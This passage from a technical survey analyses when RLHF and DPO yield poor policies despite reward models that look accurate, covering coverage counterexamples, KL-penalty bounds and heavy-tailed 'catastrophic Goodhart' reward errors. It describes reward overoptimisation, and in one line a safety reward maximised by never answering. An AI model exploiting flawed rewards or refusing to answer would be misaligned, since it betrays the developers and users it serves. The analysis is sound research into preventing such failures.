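### The three-response example without a penalty

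Without a KL penalty, the trained policy in the three-response example always gives C, which has the highest learned reward. The policy's regret is 1, the worst possible in this example, although the mean absolute error on the data is only 0.0011. The reference policy's regret is 0.2505, so training makes the regret about four times as large.

For C to overtake A, the error in the reward model's estimate of the gap between them must be at least 1. This adds least to the mean absolute error on the data when only C's reward is wrong, in which case it adds $0.001\times1=0.001$. A mean absolute error below 0.001 therefore rules this outcome out, but the error in the example is 0.0001 above that threshold. More generally, a rare response with probability $p$ in the data and a true reward $\Delta$ below the best can be ranked first once the error reaches $p\Delta$. For a 100-token sequence with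 a probability of $10^{-470}$, no achievable error is small enough to prevent this. If the data never contain the response, even zero error on the data allows a regret of $\Delta$.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), a paper on planning with a learned model of an environment, gives a counterexample with sequences. The planner chooses a string of $L$ bits, and its model is accurate for every string except the all-zeros string, whose value it overestimates. The planner picks that string and loses 1/4, with a density ratio of $2^L$, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. Few strings are simpler to describe, so a simple string can still be poorly covered by the data. In another example, an action has an average reward of 0.9 but the model predicts 0.1. The planner therefore takes a safe action worth 0.5 and loses 0.4, even though the model's predictions about the chosen action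 are exact.

More data of the same kind would prevent the failure in the three-response example. About 200 of 100,000 comparisons would include C, and the standard error of its estimated reward would be about 0.15, so an overestimate of 1 would be more than six standard errors above the true value. An example in which the failure persists at every sample size has to be constructed differently.

### A failure at every sample size

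Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample in Theorem 3.9. It has one prompt, four responses and a reward linear in three known features, with true weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The last column of the table gives the fitted rewards for large $n$ in the unlucky case described below.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
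| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and one is between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons determine the second weight more precisely as $n$ grows. Only the comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gives information about the first weight. The true reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower than that of $a_3$, so under the Bradley-Terry model $a_2$ wins this comparison with probability 0.27.

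If it does win, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the model class permits. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and the weight vector to have length at most 2. With the second weight near 0.1, the first is about 1.36 instead of −1. Once the first weight is positive, $a_1$ outranks $a_4$ and $a_2$ outranks $a_3$, whatever the second weight is. The greedy policy then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 in reward compared with $a_4$.

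The published proof multiplies 0.26, a lower bound on the chance of the unlucky label, by 0.5, a lower bound on the chance that the other comparisons behave normally. This gives an expected regret of at least 0.13, and the theorem states 0.1. The factor of 0.5 is cautious because the other comparisons almost always behave normally for large $n$, where the expected regret is close to 0.27. The proof assumes $n>500$ at this step, although the theorem covers every $n>1$. Learning still fails on smaller samples, because the limit on length could push the first weight below zero only after a rare, very one-sided run of results between $a_1$ and $a_2$.

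Meanwhile, the reward model becomes accurate on the data as $n$ grows. The first weight is off by 2.36, but this affects one comparison in $n$, so it adds $2.36/\sqrt n$ to the root-mean-square error in reward differences. The coverage factor for $a_1$ against $a_4$ is $\sqrt n$, because the two differ only in the first feature. Multiplying this error by the coverage factor gives 2.36 at every sample size. The best response is better covered, with a coverage factor close to 1 against $a_3$. Pessimistic methods can use this difference in coverage, as a later section explains.

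Zhu and colleagues also simulated the construction with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As $n$ grew, the error on the data shrank but the greedy policy remained bad, while the regret of a pessimistic policy fell towards zero. The simulation confirms the calculation, including for samples smaller than the proof covers, but it doesn't show how often real datasets resemble the construction.

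The construction requires exactly one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ however large $n$ is, so the mix of comparisons changes with the sample size. If 1% of comparisons were between these two, 1,000 comparisons would include about ten, and the probability of $a_2$ winning more than half of ten would be only 3%. The theorem rules out a guarantee that depends on $n$ alone and holds for every mix of comparisons, but it does not show that collecting more data in fixed proportions fails.

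Shared features made this failure worse. No labeller compared $a_1$ with $a_3$ or $a_4$, yet $a_1$ ranked highest because it shares its first feature with $a_2$, which won by chance.

### DPO and responses outside the data

DPO can fail even without an unlucky draw of labels. Song and colleagues note that earlier counterexamples needed arbitrarily large reward errors or noiseless labels. Their Proposition 4.1 assumes only that the reference policy, which also produces the data, does not cover every response.

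Take three responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and let the reference policy give $y_3$ probability zero. The best policy $\pi^*_\beta$ under the KL penalty then also gives $y_3$ probability zero. Now consider a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Its mean squared error on the data is exactly $\varepsilon$, and its probabilities are

$$\pi(y_i)=e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*_\beta(y_i)\quad(i=1,2),\qquad \pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

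The published proof inverts the normalising constant, but the argument works once this is fixed. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives $y_3$ 9.5% of the time when $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and 63% of the time when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Since the reference policy never gives $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the regularised regret.

Regularised regret can be infinite with almost no effect on true reward, since even a probability of one in a billion on $y_3$ makes the divergence infinite. But this construction also allows $y_3$ to have a much higher probability. The implicit reward is wrong by the same amount on $y_1$ and $y_2$, and adding a constant to both rewards does not affect their comparison, so the DPO loss is the same for every share of probability that goes to $y_3$. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. With $\beta=0.1$,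 the DPO loss is lowest when $y_1$ is 148 times as probable as $y_2$. A policy that keeps this ratio but gives $y_3$ 99% of the time has the same loss as the best policy, and its ordinary regret is 0.99.

Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Even if training minimises this loss exactly, with unlimited data, some of the policies that minimise it have infinite KL divergence.

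The problem remains when the divergence is finite, as it is for language models, which never assign a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-470}$ and the trained policy produces it 9.5% of the time, the divergence is about 103. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is about 10, while the true rewards in the example differ by at most 1. The reward model's error on $y_3$ adds practically nothing to its error on the data.

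A better objection is that the proposition shows that some low-loss policies are bad, but not that gradient descent reaches them. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive an approximate rule in which each update changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability. Under this rule, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training would not reach Song and colleagues' policy. The rule assumes that the gradients for different responses are about equally large and nearly orthogonal, so that training on one response barely affects another. It also allows an unseen response that starts just above zero to gain probability. This happens whenever the responses that lose comparisons are, on balance, more probable than those that win, because lowering a probable loser frees more probability than raising an improbable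 winner uses up.

Gradient descent does move towards degenerate policies in one simplified model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO for a bag-of-words policy, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each token occurs in it. Training on one pair shifts probability away from the preferred response and towards sequences made up only of the tokens that most distinguish it from the rejected one. If labellers prefer "a good film" to "a bad film", the policy moves towards "good good good". Real language models take word order into account, so this is only a possible mechanism in their case.

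Measurements on language models are consistent with a shift of this kind. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training and found that it gradually declined. The paper interprets this as a shift towards responses outside the data, possibly including irrelevant ones. But the measurement doesn't show where the probability went. It could have gone to better answers, as it did in Song and colleagues' example with shared features.

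### Covering steps without covering whole responses

A response is a sequence of steps, such as tokens. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that when labellers compare whole sequences, or trajectories, data that covers each step is not enough to guarantee low policy regret.

Data can cover individual steps well but whole trajectories poorly. If the data contain the right choice at each step half the time, independently of the other steps, the density ratio is 2 for each step but $2^H$ for a trajectory of $H$ steps. Zhan and colleagues prove that the per-step ratio can be bounded while the trajectory ratio is exponentially larger, and the construction in their proof makes the trajectory ratio infinite.

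Their Theorem 2 turns this gap into a failure of learning. There are two possible actions, $u$ and $v$, and only the last two steps affect the reward. Two reward functions are possible. The first pays 1 for each $u$ in those steps, and the second pays 1 for each $v$. In the simplest case the endings have these probabilities and total rewards:

| Last two steps | Probability in the data | Reward if $u$ pays | Reward if $v$ pays |
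|---|---|---|---|
| $u,u$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $u,v$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $v,u$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $v,v$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action occurs half the time at each of the two steps, so the density ratio for single steps is at most 2 for any policy. But both trajectories in the data earn 1 under either reward function, so each is preferred with probability 1/2, and no number of labels can distinguish the two reward functions. For any policy, the regrets under the two reward functions add up to at least 2, so at least one is 1 or more. This holds for every learning method, including pessimistic ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues' example shows failure only for the greedy policy.

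Feature coverage also fails in this example. If the features record whether each of the last two actions is $u$, the compared trajectories differ by $(1,-1)$, while the two candidate best trajectories differ by $(1,1)$. The comparisons contain no information about the reward in the direction $(1,1)$.

Even when the data cover whole trajectories, the amount of coverage limits how fast any method can learn. Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 3 uses a trajectory that makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the data and is either slightly better or slightly worse than all the others. Only comparisons that include this trajectory help determine whether it is better or worse. So for some problems with trajectory ratio $C$, no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{C/N}$ from $N$ comparisons. With a ratio of 1,000, guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 on such problems takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons.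 The square-root bound in the previous section depends on coverage in the same way, so its dependence on coverage can't be improved in general.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that coverage of steps is sufficient, up to factors polynomial in $H$, even when labellers compare whole trajectories. This later result does not contradict Theorem 2, because it assumes that the data came from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. No Markov policy could have produced the data in the table, where the last action is always the opposite of the one before and the state does not record the earlier action. A Markov policy that chose $u$ and $v$ equally often would also produce $u,u$ and $v,v$, and comparisons involving those endings would reveal which action is rewarded.

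This resolution does not help much with language models. The state of a language model is the text written so far, so by the last token the state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of trajectories. A dataset can therefore contain every sentence of a good answer, spread over many responses, without covering that answer. Jia and colleagues see the main gains in settings such as robotics.

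### What the counterexamples establish

A single counterexample, however artificial, disproves the claim that a reward model with a small error on its data always yields a policy with low regret. It does not establish how often training produces the bad reward model. Zhu and colleagues give a probability of 27%, but only for a dataset designed around one decisive comparison. Song and colleagues show that the DPO loss cannot separate good policies from bad ones, but do not determine which an optimiser finds. Zhan and colleagues show that any method must fail for one of two reward functions, without saying which is more plausible.

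General lower bounds have the same limitation. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers the case where the class of reward functions does not contain the true one. It proves that the loss from this misfit and the loss from limited data are both unavoidable, even for a learner whose output lies outside the class. The result concerns the worst problem in a family with a given coverage budget, so a particular problem in the family may be much easier.

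Bad cases should nevertheless occur more often than their individual probabilities suggest, because optimisation searches for the response with the highest learned reward, and a single overrated response is enough to produce a bad policy. In the three-response example, a response like C that appears in one comparison with A and one with B has about a 10% chance of winning both. With 50 such responses whose rewards are unrelated, the chance that at least one wins both is over 99%. A language model can produce far more than 50 poor responses that are rare in the data.

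### The reply that learned networks generalise

That calculation treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. A natural objection is that neural networks learn similar rewards for similar responses. A network trained on thousands of comparisons showing that labellers dislike incoherent text will probably give a low score to an incoherent response it has never seen. If so, the reward functions in the counterexamples are possible in principle, but training would rarely find them.

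The reply works only if what the network learns from common responses also determines the rewards of the rare ones that optimisation will reach. Feature coverage is one precise version of this assumption, and a single shared feature was enough to repair the three-response example. But in Zhu and colleagues' problem, where the reward is linear, the features are known and the model class contains the truth, learning still fails because the comparisons barely vary in one direction. Li and colleagues point out that the true weights cannot be identified when the features do not span the whole space. Generalisation then depends on which of the many reward functions that fit the data training selects, and the coverage bounds do not address this.

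A reward model's good results on held-out comparisons are weak evidence that a policy trained on it will reply well. Held-out pairs usually come from the same distribution as the training pairs, and even the faulty reward model in the three-response example does well on that distribution.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, turns the optimistic view into a theorem. It concerns the response that the learned reward ranks highest, and bounds how much true reward this choice loses on average. Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons $n$, as $e^{-cn}$ for some positive constant $c$, so that a regret of $\epsilon$ takes only on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons. The theorem needs four main assumptions:

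- The class of reward functions contains the true one.
- The class is compact, a technical condition that every finite class meets.
- Under every reward function in the class, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin.
- The choice is limited to responses that the reference policy can produce, and the same policy generates the comparisons.

The last assumption excludes Song and colleagues' unseen response and Zhu and colleagues' changing mix of comparisons. It does not exclude rare responses, which can make $c$ extremely small. In the three-response example, the chance that $n$ comparisons never include C is $0.998^n$, which is still 13.5% after 1,000 comparisons. If the responses' rewards are unrelated, a dataset without C leaves its reward undetermined, so $c$ can be no larger than about 0.002. By the same argument, if a poor response has a probability of $10^{-470}$,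 the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size. The theorem shows that $c$ is positive, but not that it is large enough to matter. A useful value would again require comparisons of common responses to determine the rewards of rare ones.

The margin condition is also hard to satisfy for text. Two answers that differ by one comma have nearly equal rewards, so the best response rarely leads all others by a fixed amount. Kang interprets the condition as a separation between candidate responses that users can reliably tell apart. Mistaking one near-equivalent answer for another reduces the true reward only slightly, so a weaker condition might be enough for low regret, but the exponential rate requires the margin as stated.

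## What the KL penalty guarantees and where it fails

The bad policies in the counterexamples put much of their probability on responses that the reference policy rarely or never gives, so the KL penalty is large for them. Because the penalised objective has an exact solution, we can calculate how much protection the penalty gives and how much it reduces reward.

### The best policy under the penalty

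For a learned reward $\hat r$, the policy that maximises expected learned reward minus the penalty is

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute the result into the penalised objective of an arbitrary policy $\pi$. For each prompt, the reference policy cancels and leaves

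$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\hat\pi$ and negative otherwise. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis of RLHF on this solution. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, uses the same identity, which states that a policy falls short of the best penalised value by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

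The smaller the weight $\beta$, the more a difference in learned reward changes the odds between two responses. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=0.01$.

### A limit on the density ratio

Suppose every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. Then $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{R'/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$, which is an average of such terms, is at least $e^{-R'/\beta}$. Therefore

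$$\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{2R'/\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The second bound, which Song and colleagues prove as Lemma 4.1, follows because the KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of this ratio. Both bounds hold no matter how wrong the reward model is. Developers can enforce the limit $R'$ themselves by clipping or normalising rewards, which Song and colleagues note is standard practice.

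With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, no response can become more than $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as probable as under the reference policy, so a single sequence with a reference probability of $10^{-470}$ stays negligible. But a language model can produce very many poor responses, and the same factor applies to their combined probability. If the responses that the reward model badly overrates have a combined reference probability of one in a million, the bound allows them to make up all of the trained policy's output. It guarantees that they stay below 1% only if their combined reference probability is below about $2\times10^{-11}$.

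### What KL-ball coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues turn the limit on KL divergence into a guarantee. Assume that the data come from the reference policy and that learned rewards are at most $R'$ in size. Let $\varepsilon$ again be the mean squared error in reward differences on the data, and let $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the KL-ball coverage bound for a divergence of $2R'/\beta$. Their Theorem 4.2 then gives

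$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=O\big(C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt\varepsilon\big).$$

The earlier proof for all-policy coverage still works here, because it used the density ratio only for the trained policy and the best one. The lemma shows that the trained policy is inside the KL ball. If the true reward is also at most $R'$ in size, the lemma applies to it as well, so $\pi^*_\beta$ is inside the ball too.

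The KL ball still contains many policies that penalised training would never return, since the optimum always has the exponential form above. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) therefore requires coverage only along a one-dimensional path of exponentially reweighted policies. It also designs the distribution of labelled responses, whereas most of this literature takes the dataset as given.

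#### Why the same data gives DPO no guarantee

In the earlier DPO counterexample, the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability $1/2$ each and never gives $y_3$. Any policy with finite KL divergence from the reference policy also never gives $y_3$, so its density ratio is at most 2. KL-ball coverage therefore holds with $C_{\mathrm{KL}}=2$, and reinforcement learning on a bounded reward model has regularised regret of order $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. But all-policy coverage fails, and DPO can return a policy with infinite regularised regret on the same data.

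Two features of DPO explain the difference. First, its loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so no term penalises the policy for giving $y_3$. PPO does penalise this, because it estimates the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current policy. Second, DPO's implicit reward has no built-in upper limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning could fail in a similar way if the learned reward of a response could grow without limit, so the separation between the two methods depends on the bound on rewards.

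Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has the same guarantee if every policy outside the KL ball is discarded first. Discarding those policies is impractical for a language model, so they tested an approximation called HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

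These results agree with the direction the theory predicts, but the theorem gives no useful number here. A KL divergence of 49 means the density ratio has a geometric mean of $e^{49}$, or about $10^{21}$, so any ball that contains this policy has a coverage constant at least that large. HyPO also scored below published PPO results, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online reinforcement learning.

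### What the penalty costs

Regularised regret leaves out the reward that $\pi^*_\beta$ itself gives up to stay near the reference policy. Since $\pi^*_\beta$ maximises the penalised objective, any comparison policy $\pi$ satisfies $J_\beta(\pi)\le J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)$. Writing out the penalties and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

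So no policy can beat the regularised optimum by more than $\beta$ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy. The same step for the trained policy gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathrm{Regret}_\beta(\hat\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reward lost to the KL penalty depends on how rare good responses are under the reference policy. A policy that samples only from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$, so at $\beta=0.1$ its expected reward can exceed that of the regularised optimum by at most 0.46. A policy that always gives one particular response with reference probability $10^{-30}$ has a divergence of about 69, so the bound is 6.9, which guarantees nothing if rewards range from 0 to 1.

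Whether this is a loss depends on what the developer wants. Xiong and colleagues argue that the policy with the highest reward is often not the desired one, because users also want varied answers that stay faithful to the original model. Their example is a safety reward, which a policy can maximise by never answering. On this view the penalty represents a second goal, but if the true reward already includes everything that matters, the loss is real.

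### The three-response example at three values of β

In the three-response example, the reference policy gives C with probability 0.001, and the reward model's only error is to score C at 1.1 instead of 0. The closed form gives the policies below. The last column shows the regret each policy would have if the learned reward were correct.

| $\beta$ | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C | KL divergence | Regret | Regret with the true reward |
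|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 37.7% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 6.66 | 0.978 | 0.000 |

At $\beta=1$ the policy stays close to the reference policy, and its regret of 0.19 is only slightly better than the reference policy's 0.25. Almost all of this regret comes from the penalty, since even a perfect reward model would bring it no lower than 0.189. The regularised regret is only 0.0006, so the policy would look excellent under a guarantee on regularised regret alone.

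At $\beta=0.01$ the penalty adds no regret of its own, but it no longer protects the policy. Although C's learned reward is only 0.1 higher than A's, dividing that gap by $\beta$ gives 10, and the resulting factor of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ more than makes up for C being 500 times rarer than A. The regret is nearly as high as with no penalty.

Between these values, $\beta=0.1$ is large enough to keep C rare and small enough to let A replace B. The best value is about 0.084, with a regret of 0.008. The bound that uses average density ratios also falls, from 1.15 without a penalty to 0.098 on the regularised regret at $\beta=0.1$. The actual regularised regret is 0.005.

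### Why error on the data does not determine β

In this example, the overrated response becomes more probable than the good one when

$$\beta<\frac{\hat r(C)-\hat r(A)}{\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)\big)}=\frac{0.1}{\log500}\approx0.016.$$

A developer can compute both parts of this fraction but cannot tell from them whether C is really the best response. If it were, a small $\beta$ would be the right choice.

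We can't use the error on the data to choose $\beta$ either. Suppose a second reward model gives C a reward of −1.1 instead of 1.1. Its mean absolute error and mean squared error on the data are the same as the first model's. But underrating a bad response does no harm, so the regret falls to 0.003 at $\beta=0.1$ and to practically zero at $\beta=0.01$. The first reward model needs a $\beta$ near 0.08, while for the second a smaller $\beta$ is always better.

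$\beta=0.1$ is not a safe default for this level of error either. If C is ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.0001, and has a learned reward of 3.48, the mean squared error is still 0.0012, but at $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives C almost always. *PoEM* similarly warns that its own predictions can fail because a rare response with a large reward error can dominate the outcome, even though it is missing from the calibration data and leaves the measured coverage unchanged. To choose $\beta$, developers need some evidence about the trained policies' responses, such as new human labels on the outputs of policies trained at several values of $\beta$.

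#### When every β does badly

Sometimes no choice of $\beta$ works well. Huang and colleagues prove this using an example with two prompts and $n$ comparisons. On both prompts, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time. On the second prompt, the safe response has reward 1/2, and two rare responses each have reference probability $1/(2n)$. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the class of reward functions allows either assignment. With probability at least 6%, no comparison contains either rare response, and the fitted reward may then swap their values.

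- If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, the worthless response gets too much probability, and the policy's regret against always giving the safe response is at least 1/16.
- If $\beta$ is larger, the policy moves too little on the first prompt, where the safe response is better than the others by an amount proportional to $1/\log n$. The regret is then at least about $0.04/\log n$.

Squaring the number of comparisons only halves the second bound, whereas a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would fall far faster. The safe response has a density ratio of 2, so the data cover a good policy well. The result therefore supports an earlier conjecture by Song and colleagues that single-policy coverage is not enough for KL-penalised training. But the problem changes with $n$, as in Zhu and colleagues' counterexample, so the result rules out a fast rate that holds for every problem, but not eventual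 success on a fixed problem.

The upper bounds have the same logarithm. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the density ratio can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$, so the guarantee $e^{1/\beta}\sqrt\varepsilon$ falls below 1 only when $\beta$ exceeds $2/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Even with a mean squared error of one in a million, $\beta$ must exceed 0.14. Sharper bounds on regularised regret reduce the number of comparisons required at a fixed $\beta$, but they do not remove the regret that the penalty adds.

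*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the KL penalty is weak enough to allow low regret, a basic policy-gradient method can need exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a reference policy that covers the best responses well. To bring regret below a small target, the penalty's weight must shrink in proportion to the target. A penalty this weak lets training temporarily drive down the probability of the best responses, and strongly counteracts the drop only after that probability has fallen exponentially. A real run may therefore stop far from the closed-form solution, which is where training would end if it succeeded.

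#### Evidence from training runs

Experiments show that weak penalties can be harmful, though they do not isolate the mechanism in the example. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train a model on a summarisation task. After one pass through the data, its win rate was 55.8% at $\beta=0.05$ and 14.7% at $\beta=0.005$. After four passes, the win rates were 38.0% and 0.5%. Since DPO does not apply the penalty to samples from the policy being trained, these runs are weak evidence of how weak the penalty can be in PPO before it does harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared PPO with and without the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the penalised policy did much better. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the penalty was unnecessary.

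*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training runs succeeded without any KL penalty. At least one of these runs used rule-based rewards, such as checks of whether an answer is correct. Such rewards do not come from human comparisons, so that run's success is weak evidence that a learned reward model is safe without the penalty.

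### A small KL divergence can hide a huge density ratio

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy rarely gives adds little to it, even if its ratio is very large. Song and colleagues calculate that when the divergence is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the ratio on a response can be as large as about $e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}/\pi(y\mid x)}$. For example, a policy with a divergence of at most 1 can give a response 1% of the time even if the reference policy gives it with probability $10^{-45}$. They therefore need an assumption about $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ as well as a limit on the KL divergence.

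If true rewards are bounded, giving one bad response 1% of the time lowers expected true reward by at most 1% of the reward range. The larger danger is that the learned reward for that response might be enormous. A policy could then get a very high average learned reward from rare bad responses, and training could do little to improve the rest.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such policies exist whenever the learned reward has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. The paper writes the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error.

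Their Theorem 1 concerns distributions of numbers. Take any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, choose a threshold $t$, and raise the probability of values above $t$ to $c/t$. The mean rises by about $c$ or more, while the KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log\big(1/P(U>t)\big)$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by a fixed amount, by shifting probability to outcomes with $U>t$, shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The mean can therefore be made arbitrarily large with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

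For instance, let $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$, which gives a mean of 1.5. Raising the probability that $U$ exceeds one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases the mean to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With a light exponential tail, $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, raising the mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

Theorem 3 extends this to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can then raise the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, and its KL divergence is no larger than that of the reward distributions. If the true reward has a light tail, its mean approaches the reference policy's mean as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the combined result catastrophic Goodhart: the learned reward goes to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than before training, so the regret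 is at least that of the reference policy. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

This part of the argument does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. It is also consistent with the closed form above, where a heavy-tailed reward makes $Z(x)$ infinite at every $\beta$, so no regularised optimum exists. Song and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming bounded rewards. A reward model with a finite context window also has a largest possible reward, but Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy if it looks heavy up to very large values. In that case $R'$ exists, but it is so large that $e^{2R'/\beta}$ is too large to give a useful guarantee.

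#### Light tails and independence

With light tails the result can be the opposite. In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward of the regularised optimum goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero, if the true reward is unbounded, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails. The last step of the published proof assumes that the limit is infinite, but independence allows a direct argument. Since $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, the penalised optimum reweights true reward and error separately. The error then has no effect on the distribution of true reward, and a smaller $\beta$ always helps, as long as the tails are light enough for $Z(x)$ to stay finite.

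This guarantee depends mainly on the error being independent of the true reward. All rewards in the three-response example are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible, but $\beta=0.01$ still fails because the worst response is also the overrated one. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which the true reward is normally distributed and the error has mean zero at every level of true reward but is large only for responses of middling quality. Strong optimisation then selects middling responses with large errors, and the true reward stops improving. They suspect that real errors depend on true reward, and that this explains why experiments have found overoptimisation in reward models whose tails look light.

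#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal, which indicates light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also light-tailed.

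A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the experiment also used an adversarial optimisation method to search for high-reward sequences. The best sequence scored about 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. The gain exceeds the KL penalty only if $\beta$ is below about 0.002.

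This is somewhat reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it measured the learned reward, whereas the theory depends on that reward's error. Kwa and colleagues think it is possible but unusual for a light-tailed reward to have a heavy-tailed error. They expect heavy tails to be more likely in future reward sources, since many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, have them.

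#### Would training find these policies?

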